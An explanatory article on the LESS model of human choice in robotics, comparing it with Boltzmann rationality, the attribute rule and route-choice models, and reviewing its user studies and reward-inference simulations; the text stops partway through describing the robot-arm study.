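# The LESS model: accounting for similar options when predicting human behavior and learning from it

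## The Boltzmann-rational model and the problem of near-duplicate options

LESS, short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections", is a mathematical model of how people choose among possible courses of action. Andreea Bobu, Dexter Scobee, Jaime Fisac, Shankar Sastry and Anca Dragan introduced it in *LESS is More* (2020) at the ACM/IEEE International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction. The paper won the conference's Best Paper Award, according to its project page, *Robot Models of Human Behavior*. *LESS is More* argues that the Boltzmann-rational model, a standard model of human choice in robotics, gives too much probability to any group of similar options because it counts each one separately. LESS accounts for the similarity between options, so a near-copy of an existing option takes probability mainly from the options it resembles.

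A robot that works among people needs a model of human choice to predict what they will do, such as which way someone will walk around a table. It may also need the model to infer what a person wants from their actions. For example, when someone guides a robot arm along a path, the robot must learn what was good about that path. Roboticists call a whole sequence of states or actions, such as the arm's path from start to goal, a trajectory. They assume that the person has a reward function, which assigns each trajectory a number for how much the person values it. The reward depends on the trajectory's features, which are measured properties such as its length or distance from an obstacle.

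Prediction and inference both use the probability that a person with a given reward function takes a given trajectory. The robot predicts behavior by computing which trajectories are likely under a given reward function, and it infers a reward function by looking for ones that would have made the observed trajectory likely. An error in this probability therefore makes both less accurate.

### From Luce's rule to trajectories

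People don't always take the option with the highest reward, and their choices vary even when nothing around them changes, so a model of choice needs probabilities. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, point to an experiment in which 11 of 12 subjects did not repeat their choice when they saw the same set of options again.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a simple rule for such variable choices in 1959. Each option o has a positive value v(o), which measures how desirable it is. The probability of choosing o is its share of the total value on offer:

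P(o) = v(o) / Σ v(o′)

The sum runs over every option o′ in the choice set, the options available to the person. Someone choosing between an option with value 3 and an option with value 2 picks the first 60% of the time. Only the ratios between values matter, so doubling every value leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Luce's rule leaves open where the values come from. The Boltzmann-rational model, which takes its name from a formula in statistical physics, makes each value the exponential of the option's reward, v(o) = exp(R(o)):

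P(o) = exp(R(o)) / Σ exp(R(o′))

Computer scientists call this function the softmax, and economists call the same model multinomial logit. The exponential keeps every value positive, even when the reward is negative. It also turns differences in reward into ratios of probability, so one extra unit of reward multiplies an option's odds relative to any other option by about 2.72.

Many versions of the model multiply the reward inside the exponential by a rationality parameter, usually written β. The Stanford AI Lab, in a post on modelling risky humans, uses this form to relax the assumption that people always pick the best option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the choices concentrate on the option with the highest reward. If one of two options is better by one unit of reward, the person picks it 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and over 99% at β = 5. Bobu and colleagues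 leave β out of their basic equations, which amounts to setting it to 1. This loses little generality because, as Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only the product of the two can be inferred from choices.

The last step takes the model from a short list of options to trajectories. A robot arm can follow infinitely many paths between two points, so the sum becomes an integral and the probability becomes a density:

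p(ξ) = exp(R(φ(ξ))) / ∫ exp(R(φ(ξ′))) dξ′

Here ξ is a trajectory and φ(ξ) is the list of its features. The density of a single path has no meaning on its own. To get the probability that a person passes to the right of an obstacle, for example, we add up the density over all the paths that do so.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

In Luce's rule, the odds between two options a and b are v(a)/v(b), because the total in the denominator cancels. In the Boltzmann-rational model with β they are

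P(a) / P(b) = exp(β[R(a) − R(b)])

No third option appears in this expression, so adding or removing other options cannot change the odds between a and b. Choice theorists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

*LESS is More* illustrates the problem with a small example. A person can reach a goal by either of two equally good paths, one on the left and one on the right. The Boltzmann-rational model gives each a probability of 0.5. If there are two more paths on the right, almost identical to the first, all four have the same reward and each gets 0.25. The probability of going left has halved, although the left path hasn't changed and the person has gained no real alternative to it. With 99 paths on the right, it would fall to 0.01.

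This result follows from IIA. The odds between the left path and the original right path must stay even, and each new path must also have even odds against the left one, so the left path ends up with a quarter of the probability. Raising β does not help, since it multiplies a difference in reward that is zero. Near-duplicates can even outweigh a real preference. If the left path is better by one unit of reward and β is 1, the model predicts that the person goes left 73% of the time when there is a single path on the right, but only about 48% of the time when there are three copies of that path.

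The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, in a review of Luce's book for the *American Economic Review*. It is now usually presented as the red bus/blue bus problem. A traveller can go by car or by blue bus. If the operator adds a red bus that is otherwise identical, one would expect the chance of taking the car to stay the same and the chance of taking the blue bus to halve. Luce's rule instead lowers both probabilities by the same proportion. Blavatskyy (2024) notes in *Debreu's choice model* that Debreu's own example used a Debussy quartet, Beethoven's eighth symphony, and the same symphony with a different conductor.

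Gul and colleagues give a numerical version with three buses of different colours and a train. When only one bus is on offer, the traveller picks it over the train with probability 0.6. When all three buses are on offer, the traveller picks each bus with probability 0.2 and the train with probability 0.4, as one would expect of somebody who ignores colour. Luce's rule cannot produce this pattern. The first choice fixes the ratio of a bus's value to the train's at three to two, so with three buses the train's share would be 2/11, or about 18%. Economists who estimate such models call this the duplicates problem.

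In the settings for which economists developed the model, an analyst can often deal with duplicates by hand. When the options are a few means of transport, for example, it is easy to see that two buses belong together. Bobu and colleagues argue that roboticists applied a model for distinct options to a space where options are rarely distinct. Moving one point of an arm's path by a millimetre formally produces another trajectory, with nearly the same features and reward. Every trajectory has many such neighbours, but some have more than others. If there is more room to pass an obstacle on the right than on the left, the set of right-hand paths is larger, so the model predicts that people will go right more often, even when they don't care about the extra room.

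Pitis observes that for continuous options the softmax needs a reference measure, a rule for how much each region of the space counts, and that choosing this measure is an extra modelling decision. Describing the same arm movements by joint angles instead of hand positions can change how much of the space each group of similar paths occupies, and therefore the predicted probabilities.

Options can also overlap when a decision is made in steps. Gul and colleagues point out that two different sequences of decisions may lead to the same outcome, so a decision tree can contain duplicates even when no two final outcomes are alike.

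### The case for the softmax

Pitis gives a serious defence of IIA by deriving the softmax from general requirements on how an artificial agent should choose when its choices must be partly random. The central requirement is a form of IIA, under which the odds between two actions may depend only on the difference between their values. Another is monotonicity, which means that a better action must always be more probable than a worse one.

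Let ψ(d) be the odds of choosing one action over another whose value is lower by d. Suppose the value of action a exceeds that of b by d₁, and the value of b exceeds that of c by d₂. The odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c, so ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β above zero, which gives the softmax. With only two actions the argument fails, because any increasing function of the difference in value meets the requirements. Pitis adds further axioms, about choice under risk and about how much an agent should value having options, to settle how such an agent should plan over many steps.

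The Boltzmann-rational model also has a practical benefit, because a designer can add or remove actions without recalibrating an agent's relative preferences among the rest. Pitis also notes that several independent lines of work lead to the same formula, including theories in which people perceive values with random noise and theories in which information takes effort to acquire.

This is a strong argument about design. Pitis uses the axioms to prescribe what an agent should do, whereas Luce wanted to describe human choice. A robot that predicts people needs the descriptive claim, which has weaker support. Breitmoser (2018), in *The axiomatic foundation of logit*, derives the same formula from IIA and other assumptions, including that relabelling the options makes no difference and that changing the value of a third option does not affect the odds between two others. In Breitmoser's review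 of the behavioural evidence, typical experiments seem to violate these two assumptions. Pitis also applies IIA to single actions at each step, and leaves open whether this implies IIA for whole trajectories, which the standard model in robotics assumes.

Pitis concludes that IIA breaks down when actions are correlated, so the softmax is the right choice only when they are independent of one another. If a language model chooses among 11 responses of equal value, and ten are paraphrases of one another, the softmax gives the paraphrases a total probability of about 91% and the distinct response about 9%. The arithmetic is the same as for the paths on the right.

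### Nested logit and the attribute rule

The remedy that Pitis recommends dates from the 1970s. In nested logit, which Daniel McFadden set out in 1978, the modeller first sorts the options into groups, or nests. The person then chooses a nest and afterwards an option inside it. IIA still holds within each nest, with a rationality parameter β for choices made there, while a second parameter μ governs how strongly the nests compete. For the example with one path on the left and three equally good ones on the right, putting each side in its own nest gives

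P(left) = 1 / (1 + 3^(μ/β))

When μ equals β, the probability is 0.25, as in the Boltzmann model. It approaches 0.5 as μ becomes small relative to β. When μ is half of β, the probability is about 0.37, which would suit a person who sees the right-hand paths as similar but not interchangeable.

Nested logit requires the modeller to know the groups in advance and to put each option in exactly one of them. Cross-nested logit lets the groups overlap. Knowing the groups in advance is the harder requirement to meet for trajectories, because they vary continuously, with no obvious boundaries between groups.

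Gul and colleagues offer a different solution, the attribute rule, and LESS starts from it. They treat each option as a bundle of attributes. The person first picks an attribute, with a probability that depends on how desirable it is, and then picks one of the options that have it. For an option o in a choice set O, the rule is

P(o) = Σₓ [ w(x) / Σ w(x′) ] × [ s(x, o) / Σ s(x, o′) ]

The outer sum runs over the attributes x that o has. The first bracket divides w(x), the desirability of x, by the total desirability of all attributes x′ that at least one option in O has. The second bracket divides s(x, o), the degree to which o has x, by the sum of s(x, o′) over all options o′ in O. Each bracket has the form of Luce's rule. If no two options share an attribute, the second bracket equals 1 and the formula reduces to Luce's rule.

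In the bus example, the rule uses two attributes, "bus" with desirability 3 and "train" with desirability 2. The person chooses "bus" with probability 0.6 however many buses there are, so each of three buses gets 0.2. In the path example, the attributes "left" and "right" are equally desirable, so the left path keeps its probability of 1/2 and each of the three right-hand paths gets 1/6. Bobu and colleagues give the same figures as the output of LESS on their conference poster for *LESS is More*.

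Options can also overlap in part, which a strict division into nests cannot represent. Gul and colleagues describe three airlines and a traveller who likes two destinations equally and does not care which airline flies there. Airline r serves both destinations, s only the first and t only the second. Between r and s, the traveller always picks r when the second destination comes to mind and picks it half the time when the first does, so the probability of r is 3/4. The same holds between r and t. With all three on offer, the probability of r is 1/2, but Luce's rule, fitted to the two pairwise choices, gives 3/5. In Amos Tversky's earlier model, elimination by aspects (1972), a person picks one attribute after another and discards the options that lack it until one remains. Gul and colleagues show that this model cannot closely approximate the airline probabilities either.

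They also prove that the attribute rule keeps as much of IIA as duplicates allow. Given a rich enough variety of options, it is the only rule under which both independence holds between non-overlapping sets of options and removing a duplicate does not change the probabilities of unrelated options.

The rule does not supply the list of attributes. Gul and colleagues insist that attributes belong to the person choosing, not to the objects. For someone who cares only about colour, a red bus and a yellow bus are not duplicates. They recover the attributes from a record of choices across many sets of options. A robot that watches someone move an arm a few times has no such record, and its options form a continuum, so Bobu and colleagues replace shared attributes with a measure of similarity between trajectory features.

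## How LESS discounts similar trajectories, and how well it predicts people

### From shared attributes to similarity

LESS carries the attribute rule over to trajectories in two steps. The first step treats a trajectory's whole list of features as its one attribute, so two trajectories share an attribute only if all their features are equal. The desirability of the attribute is the exponential of its reward, as in the Boltzmann-rational model. For a finite set of trajectories this gives

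P(ξ) = [ exp(R(φ(ξ))) / Σ exp(R(φ′)) ] × [ 1 / n(ξ) ]

The sum is over the distinct feature lists φ′ in the set, and n(ξ) is the number of trajectories with the same features as ξ, including ξ itself. Trajectories with the same features therefore share the probability of a single option equally. *LESS is More* justifies this by noting that the reward depends only on the features, so these trajectories are practically equivalent.

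Exact equality is too strict for a continuous space, where a slightly shifted path would again count as a full new option. The second step therefore replaces the count n(ξ) with a sum of degrees of similarity. The similarity s(φ(ξ), ξ′) between two trajectories is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is largest when their features coincide. The LESS model is then

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(φ(ξ))) / ∫ s(φ(ξ), ξ′) dξ′

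The symbol ∝ means "proportional to"; the values must still be scaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The denominator is an integral that gives the total similarity of ξ to all available trajectories. This integral is intractable for a robot arm, so Bobu and colleagues replace it with a sum over a finite sample of trajectories.

The example with one path on the left and three on the right shows the effect. Suppose all four have the same reward, each path has similarity 1 to itself, any two right-hand paths have similarity s, and the left path has similarity 0 to the others. The total similarity is 1 for the left path and 1 + 2s for each right-hand path, so

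P(left) = 1 / (1 + 3/(1 + 2s))

At s = 0 the four paths are unrelated and the left one has a probability of 0.25, as in the Boltzmann model. Its probability rises to 0.40 at s = 0.5 and to 0.50 at s = 1, when the right-hand paths are interchangeable. Because of this adjustment, LESS does not satisfy IIA. The odds of the left path against the original right-hand path are even when those are the only options, and rise to 1 + 2s when the other two right-hand paths are added.

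### Even coverage of features

Total similarity estimates feature density, or how crowded a region of feature space is. In the Boltzmann model, the probability that a person's trajectory has features near some value φ is proportional to exp(R(φ)) times the feature density there. LESS divides by an estimate of that density, which leaves a probability roughly proportional to exp(R(φ)). If ten times as many paths pass an obstacle at half a metre as at ten centimetres, and the person likes both distances equally, the Boltzmann model predicts that they will choose half a metre ten times as often, while LESS predicts that they will choose each distance about equally often.

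LESS makes the substantive assumption that people with no preference spread their choices evenly over features, and what counts as even depends on how the designer writes the features down. Suppose the only feature is the distance d from an obstacle, which runs from 0 to 1 metre, and the person does not care about it. With a fine-grained similarity measure, LESS predicts that half of the choices have d below 0.5 metres. If the designer uses d² as the feature instead, LESS predicts that half have d below about 0.71 metres, even though the person and the paths are the same. Pitis's point about the reference measure therefore also applies to LESS, except that the designer sets the measure through the features rather than through the description of the arm's movements.

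Units also matter when there are several features, because LESS uses a single distance across all of them. If the designer changes clearance from metres to centimetres but leaves length in metres, a difference in clearance counts a hundred times as much as before. LESS can then treat paths that were near-duplicates as distinct options.

The choice of features has an even larger effect. If length were the only feature in the left-right example, all four paths would have identical features, and LESS would give each a probability of one quarter, as the Boltzmann model does. To give the left path one half, the features must include one that separates left from right, even though the person's reward doesn't depend on it. This is hard to reconcile with the justification for the first step, which treats trajectories as equivalent when they agree on everything the reward depends on. *LESS is More*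 allows features that count towards similarity without affecting the reward, and tests in simulation what happens when the robot's model lacks some of them. It also allows the designer to use the whole trajectory as its own feature list. The designer then doesn't have to choose features, but the result again depends on how the designer describes the movement.

In the doctoral dissertation *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, which reprints the model, Bobu (2023) treats the dependence on features as a strength. People may group the many paths around an obstacle into "left" and "right" when deciding, and a robot that knows the features people use can group the options the same way. This fits the view of Gul and colleagues that attributes belong to the person choosing. But LESS can group options as people do only if somebody has already identified the features people use.

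### The bandwidth

For the similarity measure, Bobu and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped function of the distance between two feature lists:

s(φ(ξ), ξ′) = [ 1 / (σ√(2π)) ] × exp( −‖φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)‖² / (2σ²) )

The bandwidth σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Two trajectories whose features are σ apart have 61% of the maximum similarity, and at 3σ they have about 1%.

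Both very small and very large bandwidths turn LESS back into the Boltzmann model, provided that no two trajectories have exactly the same features. Suppose that the only feature is a path's average horizontal position, that the left path is at 0 and the right-hand paths are at 9, 10 and 11, and that all rewards are equal. The formula then gives:

| Bandwidth σ | P(left) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 |
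| 1 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.26 |

At σ = 0.1 no path resembles any other, so all paths have the same total similarity and dividing by it changes nothing. The same happens at σ = 30, where all paths resemble each other almost equally. LESS corrects for the near-duplicates only when the bandwidth σ is large compared with the gaps between them and small compared with the gap between the left and right paths.

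*LESS is More* sets the bandwidth automatically from a finite sample of trajectories:

σ* = argmax Σ log Σ s(φ(ξ), ξ′)

Both sums run over the sample. The rule treats the summed similarities as a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on each data point and adds the curves up, and picks the bandwidth σ that makes the sample most likely. As printed, however, the inner sum includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, which equals 1/(σ√(2π)) and grows without limit as σ approaches zero. No positive σ is therefore optimal, and following the rule literally would shrink σ towards zero. For trajectories with distinct features, this would return the Boltzmann model that LESS is meant to replace.

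This is a well-known problem in statistics. *Kernel Estimator and Bandwidth Selection for Density and its Derivatives* (2020) notes that plain likelihood has a trivial maximum at a bandwidth of zero, and gives the usual remedy, which is to leave each point out of its own density estimate. *Bandwidth Selectors on Semiparametric Bayesian Networks* (2025) describes the same problem and remedy. *A flexible method for estimating luminosity functions via Kernel Density Estimation* (2022), a paper on astronomical data, found that leaving out a single point was not enough when observations repeat exactly, and left out the repeats as well. Paths on a grid often share exactly the same features, so a designer might need to leave out repeats there too.

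The self-term should be left out only when choosing the bandwidth. It has to stay in the LESS formula, because without it an isolated trajectory would have a total similarity near zero and therefore a very high probability.

Readers cannot recover the paper's bandwidths from the printed rule, and it is unclear how Bobu and colleagues computed them. Bobu's dissertation prints the same rule, and the project page lists a talk and the paper but no code. They may have left out the self-term without saying so, or searched a limited range of values. The kernel also uses the normalizing constant for a single feature. With k features, a proper density would need (σ√(2π))^k, and without it a rule corrected for the self-term would favour wider bandwidths. Neither problem affects the LESS formula once σ is fixed, because the constant cancels there.

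### Similar corrections in transport research

Researchers who model how drivers choose routes had already met the same problem, because many routes share most of their roads. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire, in *Discrete Choice Methods and Their Applications to Short Term Travel Decisions*, describe a commuter with three routes that all take time T. Route 1 is separate from the others, while routes 2a and 2b are the same except for a short section that takes time δ. Multinomial logit gives each route a probability of one third, even when δ is so small that one would expect about one half for route 1.

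Cascetta and colleagues proposed one remedy, C-logit, in 1996. It subtracts a "commonality factor" from each route's utility, the economists' counterpart of reward. The factor is a weight times the logarithm of the route's total overlap with all available routes, including itself. The overlap between two routes is the ratio of the length they share to the geometric mean of their lengths, with that ratio raised to a power that the analyst chooses or estimates.

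When the weight and the logit scale are both 1, C-logit makes each route's probability proportional to exp(utility) divided by total overlap, because subtracting a logarithm inside an exponential is the same as dividing outside it. This is the LESS formula for a finite set of options, with shared road in place of similar features. The algebra of LESS therefore appeared in transport research 24 years before *LESS is More*. The newer parts are the link to the attribute rule, the feature-based similarity that extends the formula to continuous trajectories, and the use of the model by robots.

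A second remedy, path-size logit, adds the logarithm of a route's "size" to its utility. A route that shares no roads has size 1. When routes are equally long, a section shared by two of them counts half towards the size of each. In the commuter's case, routes 2a and 2b each have size (T + δ)/(2T). With the scale set to 1, the probability of route 1 is T/(2T + δ). This falls from one half when routes 2a and 2b coincide to one third when they share no roads.

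Experience with these models suggests that the strength of LESS's discount may need adjusting. In *Capturing Correlation in Large-Scale Route Choice Models*, Frejinger and Bierlaire (2006) derive the path-size term from the theory of grouped options and conclude that analysts should estimate its weight from data. They cite an earlier estimate that differed significantly from both 0 and 1. LESS fixes the corresponding weight at 1, which assumes that people discount similar options in full. Raising total similarity to a power κ would make the discount adjustable, with κ = 0 giving the Boltzmann model and κ = 1 giving LESS.

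Frejinger and Bierlaire also argue that a correction of this kind captures only part of the correlation between routes. Two routes may use different stretches of the same motorway, and a driver who dislikes that motorway will avoid both. To account for this, they added random terms shared by all routes that use the same main road. The resulting model fitted drivers' choices in GPS data from the Swedish city of Borlänge significantly better than path-size logit alone.

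Path-size logit has a further problem that carries over to LESS. Very long routes that no traveller would take still lower the utility of the sensible routes they overlap with. Total similarity in LESS likewise counts every available trajectory, however bad. Suppose a person has one path on each side of an obstacle, both equally good, and someone adds a third path that clips the obstacle on the right. Its reward is 5 units lower, and its similarity to the good right-hand path is 0.5. The Boltzmann model still predicts about 50% for the left path, since almost nobody would take the bad one. LESS predicts about 60%, because the bad path still counts against the good right-hand path.

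### The Mechanical Turk study

Testing LESS against the Boltzmann model requires knowing how much people like each option, which nobody can observe directly. So Bobu and colleagues first measured how often people preferred left to right when each side had one good path, and then added paths on the right.

The researchers recruited 80 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and was asked to choose a short path from start to goal that avoided the obstacle. In the control trial, the two good paths were mirror images in the same colour. A third, longer path ran through the obstacle and served as an attention check, and the researchers excluded 3 people based on it. The experimental trial added two more paths on the right, with the same length, colour and number of turns as the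 original right-hand path. Each person took part in only one trial.

In the control trial, 47.5% of participants chose the left path. Given that result, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23% will go left when there are three paths on the right, while LESS predicts that the share will stay at 47.5%. The observed share was 41%.

A chi-square test, which measures how far observed counts lie from predicted ones, found a significant difference for the Boltzmann model (6.27, p < 0.05) but not for LESS (0.72, p = 0.4). The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which bounds how far the true shares are from a prediction. At the 5% level, it placed them within a distance of 0.22 from the LESS prediction and 0.39 from the Boltzmann prediction. This distance combines the errors for left and right, so 0.22 corresponds to a gap of about 16 percentage points in the share going left. The data are therefore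 compatible with LESS, but also with a true share of about 32% going left, well below the LESS prediction.

The results were weaker when the researchers compared all four good paths separately. The chi-square value was 9.72 for the Boltzmann model (p < 0.05) and 5.76 for LESS (p = 0.12), and the equivalence bounds moved closer together, to 0.36 and 0.29. Both models predicted that people would divide evenly among the three right-hand paths, but people tended to favour the one that ran longest along the right edge of the grid. *LESS is More* suggests that people cared about something outside the model, such as distance from the obstacle. The published chi-square values imply that 11 or 12 of the 22 people who went right took this path, and that such an uneven split would arise by chance about 11% of the time. If the preference was real, it counts further against the Boltzmann model, which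 would have predicted even fewer than 23% on the left if it had accounted for that preference.

The comparison between left and right is less decisive than the reported test suggests, because that test treats the control trial's 47.5% as exact even though it comes from a small sample. The published percentages and group sizes imply that 19 of 40 people went left in the control trial and 15 of 37 in the experimental trial, and these counts reproduce both reported chi-square values. A likelihood-ratio test on the counts, which allows for chance variation in both groups, gives p of about 0.08 against the Boltzmann model and about 0.54 against LESS. The counts are about four times as likely under LESS as under the Boltzmann model. This analysis is not in the paper. The result still favours LESS, but one more study of the same size could easily reverse or confirm it.

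The study also tests only part of the model, because Bobu and colleagues did not compute the similarities from features with the kernel. They instead assumed a density of 1 for the left path and 3 for each path on the right, which treats the right-hand paths as perfect duplicates. The attribute rule with the attributes "left" and "right" would have made the same prediction of 47.5%, and so would C-logit if its overlap measure treated the right-hand paths as identical. The study therefore supports the general idea that people group similar paths, which all of these models share.

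Assuming the densities also removes a prediction that could have distinguished the models. With the kernel, a path between two others usually has a higher total similarity than they do, so LESS would predict that people choose it less often. The observed share of 41% on the left would fit a pairwise similarity of about 0.63 between the right-hand paths, where the Boltzmann model corresponds to 0 and the study's version of LESS to 1. With so few participants, a 95% interval around that estimate includes both 0 and 1. Testing the kernel itself would require paths at several distances from one another and a bandwidth fixed before anyone chose a path.

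## What a robot infers from demonstrations under each model

A robot that learns from a demonstration, such as a path along which someone guides its arm, starts with a list of possible reward functions and a probability for each one. After it observes a demonstration ξ, it updates the probability of each reward function θ by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | ξ) = P(ξ | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(ξ | θ′) P(θ′)

Here P(θ) is the prior, the probability of θ before the demonstration, and P(θ | ξ) is the posterior, its probability afterward. The model of human choice supplies P(ξ | θ), the probability that a person with reward function θ would choose ξ. The Boltzmann model is still a common way to compute this term. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), for example, suggests it for robots that request extra demonstrations, with β either fixed in advance or estimated together with the reward.

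### Why the alternatives affect the lesson

The role of the other trajectories is easiest to see in the odds between two reward functions, θ₁ and θ₂:

P(θ₁ | ξ) / P(θ₂ | ξ) = [P(θ₁) / P(θ₂)] × [exp(R₁(ξ)) / exp(R₂(ξ))] × [Z₂ / Z₁]

R₁(ξ) is the demonstrated trajectory's reward under θ₁, and Z₁ is the total weight of all available trajectories under θ₁. In the Boltzmann model, a trajectory's weight is the exponential of its reward, and LESS divides this by the trajectory's total similarity. For the demonstrated trajectory, this divisor is the same under both reward functions, so it cancels. The robot therefore infers different things from a demonstration under the two models only because they compute Z differently.

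Suppose a person can take one path on the left or any of three identical paths on the right, and the robot considers two hypotheses equally likely. If the person prefers the left, the left path has reward 1 and each right-hand path has reward 0. If the person prefers the right, the rewards are reversed. In the Boltzmann model, Z is e + 3, or about 5.7, under the first hypothesis and 1 + 3e, or about 9.2, under the second. After a left demonstration, the odds that the person prefers the left are e × 9.2/5.7, or about 4.4 to 1, a probability of 0.81. After a right demonstration, the odds that the person prefers the right are e × 5.7/9.2, or about 1.7 to 1, a probability of 0.63.

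LESS treats the three right-hand paths as one option, so Z is e + 1 under both hypotheses and cancels. After either demonstration, the hypothesis it supports has a probability of 0.73.

*LESS is More* describes the Boltzmann result as over-learning from demonstrations in sparse regions of feature space and under-learning from demonstrations in crowded ones. In this example, both errors come from the same tilt. Every demonstration, whichever side it takes, multiplies the odds in favour of "prefers left" by an extra 1.6, because that hypothesis gives a high reward to fewer paths. The tilt builds up over several demonstrations:

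| Demonstrations | P(prefers left), Boltzmann | P(prefers left), LESS |
|---|---|---|
| One left | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| One right | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| One left, one right | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| One left, two right | 0.60 | 0.27 |

In the last row, the Boltzmann learner still favours the left although most of the demonstrations went right.

Collecting more data does not remove the bias toward the left. Suppose the person prefers the right and chooses as LESS predicts, so that 73.1% of the demonstrations go right. The Boltzmann learner favours the right only if more than 73.5% of them do, so with enough data it concludes, very slowly, that the left is better. With four identical paths on the right, the threshold rises to 78.5% and the learner reaches the wrong conclusion much sooner. Letting the robot consider more hypotheses would not help either. If it can infer any difference in reward, three right-hand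 paths shift its estimate by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, in favour of the left. It would conclude that the left is better by 0.1 when the right is better by 1.

Over-learning and under-learning are defined relative to LESS. If people chose as the Boltzmann model predicts, someone with no preference would go right three times out of four. A left choice would then be a stronger sign of preference than a right choice, and 0.81 and 0.63 would be the correct probabilities.

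How much a robot learns from a demonstration also depends on how crowded the other regions are that each hypothesis rewards. Suppose ten identical paths run through the middle, with one path on each side. One hypothesis gives reward 1 to the left and middle paths, and the other gives reward 1 only to the right path. Although a left demonstration comes from a sparse region, the Boltzmann learner gives the first hypothesis a probability of only 0.55, while LESS gives it 0.67. The Boltzmann learner learns too little because the hypothesis that fits the demonstration also gives a high reward to the crowded middle.

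### Simulations with known rewards

The researchers first compared the two models on simulated people, whose reward functions they knew. In a grid world with two objects, a robot had to learn whether to stay close to each object or far from it. LESS and the Boltzmann model each generated demonstrations, and each model then inferred the reward from both kinds. The researchers used eight true reward functions with 150 random seeds each, giving 1,200 sets of demonstrations per generating model. They recorded how much probability the robot gave to the true reward function and whether it rated that function the most probable.

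Each model did better on the data it had generated. For the probability given to the true reward function, the interaction between the generating model and the inferring model was very large (F(1, 1199) = 965.06, p < 0.001). In follow-up tests, the matching model did significantly better on both measures, whichever model had generated the data.

Part of this result follows from probability theory. If the true reward function is equally likely to be any of the robot's candidates, and the robot's prior reflects this, no learner can pick the true one more often on average than a learner with the correct model of the person. The simulation also shows that the mismatch between LESS and the Boltzmann model is large enough to matter in an ordinary grid world. It does not test which model real people follow, so the argument for using LESS on human demonstrations still depends on evidence about people,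 for which Bobu cites the Mechanical Turk study.

Other kinds of mismatch between the model and the person can also lead a robot to infer the wrong preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and compared a robot that knew the type of bias with one that always assumed Boltzmann choice. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they do not see a larger one further away. The robot that assumes Boltzmann choice infers that the distant reward cannot be much larger.

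Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. They showed that in the worst case it can. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they could construct a hypothetical person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This example is contrived because it changes the person's behavior only at the exact actions in the data.

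Hong and colleagues proved that, under a further assumption, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the model of the person. The assumption roughly means that as one part of the reward grows, an action that has become less attractive does not become attractive again. This bound tightens as the model improves, but it does not guarantee a small error for any particular model.

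### When overconfidence gave the right answer

LESS did not outperform the Boltzmann model for every reward function, even when LESS had generated the demonstrations. Bobu examines one set of demonstrations from a case where the Boltzmann model did better. The simulated person wanted to stay away from both objects. Most of the demonstrations did this and lay in a sparse region of feature space, but two passed closer to the bottom object and lay in a more crowded region. LESS divided its probability between two explanations, that the person avoids both objects and that the person avoids only the top one. Under the Boltzmann model, the two demonstrations in the crowded region had almost no effect, and the first explanation, which was correct, received high probability.

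The Boltzmann model put high probability on the right explanation only by luck. If the two paths near the bottom object had been the ones in the sparse region, it would have put just as much on the wrong one. In another set, where the demonstrations lay in a crowded region, LESS concentrated its probability on the true reward function, while the Boltzmann model spread its probability over many.

One of the researchers' two measures, the average probability a learner assigns to the true candidate, also favours overconfidence. Suppose the evidence gives one of two candidates a 60% probability of being the true one. A learner that assigns them 60% and 40% scores 0.52 on average, while one that assigns 100% to the likelier candidate scores 0.60. The other measure, how often the most probable candidate is the true one, does not have this flaw, and the matching model did best on it too.

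### Features hidden from the robot

LESS could fail if people notice features that the robot does not. To test this, the researchers generated demonstrations with LESS using two extra features that the inferring robot did not know about, a path's average horizontal and average vertical position. These features affected which paths counted as similar but not the paths' rewards. LESS still did significantly better than the Boltzmann model on both measures (p < 0.001).

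However, all the demonstrations in this test came from LESS, which gave the LESS learner an advantage. Bobu says it is unclear whether LESS won because of this advantage or because missing features don't affect it. In the worst case Bobu describes, a hidden feature makes every path distinct to the person. The person's choices would then approach those of the Boltzmann model, and the Boltzmann learner could do better.

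In the left-right example, suppose the three right-hand paths look identical to the robot but are distinct options for the person. Someone with no preference would go right 75% of the time, and a robot using LESS would infer that the right is better by about 1.1 units of reward. This error is as large as the one the Boltzmann model makes when the paths really are duplicates. A stronger test would vary how far the hidden features separate the paths and look for the point where LESS loses its advantage.

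### The robot-arm study

In the grid world, the robot could add up the weights of all the alternatives, but for an arm it has to estimate this total, Z, from a sample. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls computing Z the main challenge in a standard method of reward inference that uses the Boltzmann model, and also estimates it from sampled trajectories. Two robots that see the same demonstration can reach different conclusions if they draw different samples. The researchers expected this to affect the Boltzmann model more than LESS.

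They recruited 12 people on campus, let them practise moving a JACO robot arm with seven joints, and asked them to guide it from a start to a goal while it carried a coffee mug. Each person did three tasks:

- In the "table" task, they kept the mug close to the table so that it would not break if it slipped.
- In the "laptop" task, they kept the mug away from a laptop.
- In the "human" task, they kept it away from their own body.

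The robot considered three features in each task: the one the person had been asked to attend to, one of the other two distances, and the efficiency of the movement.

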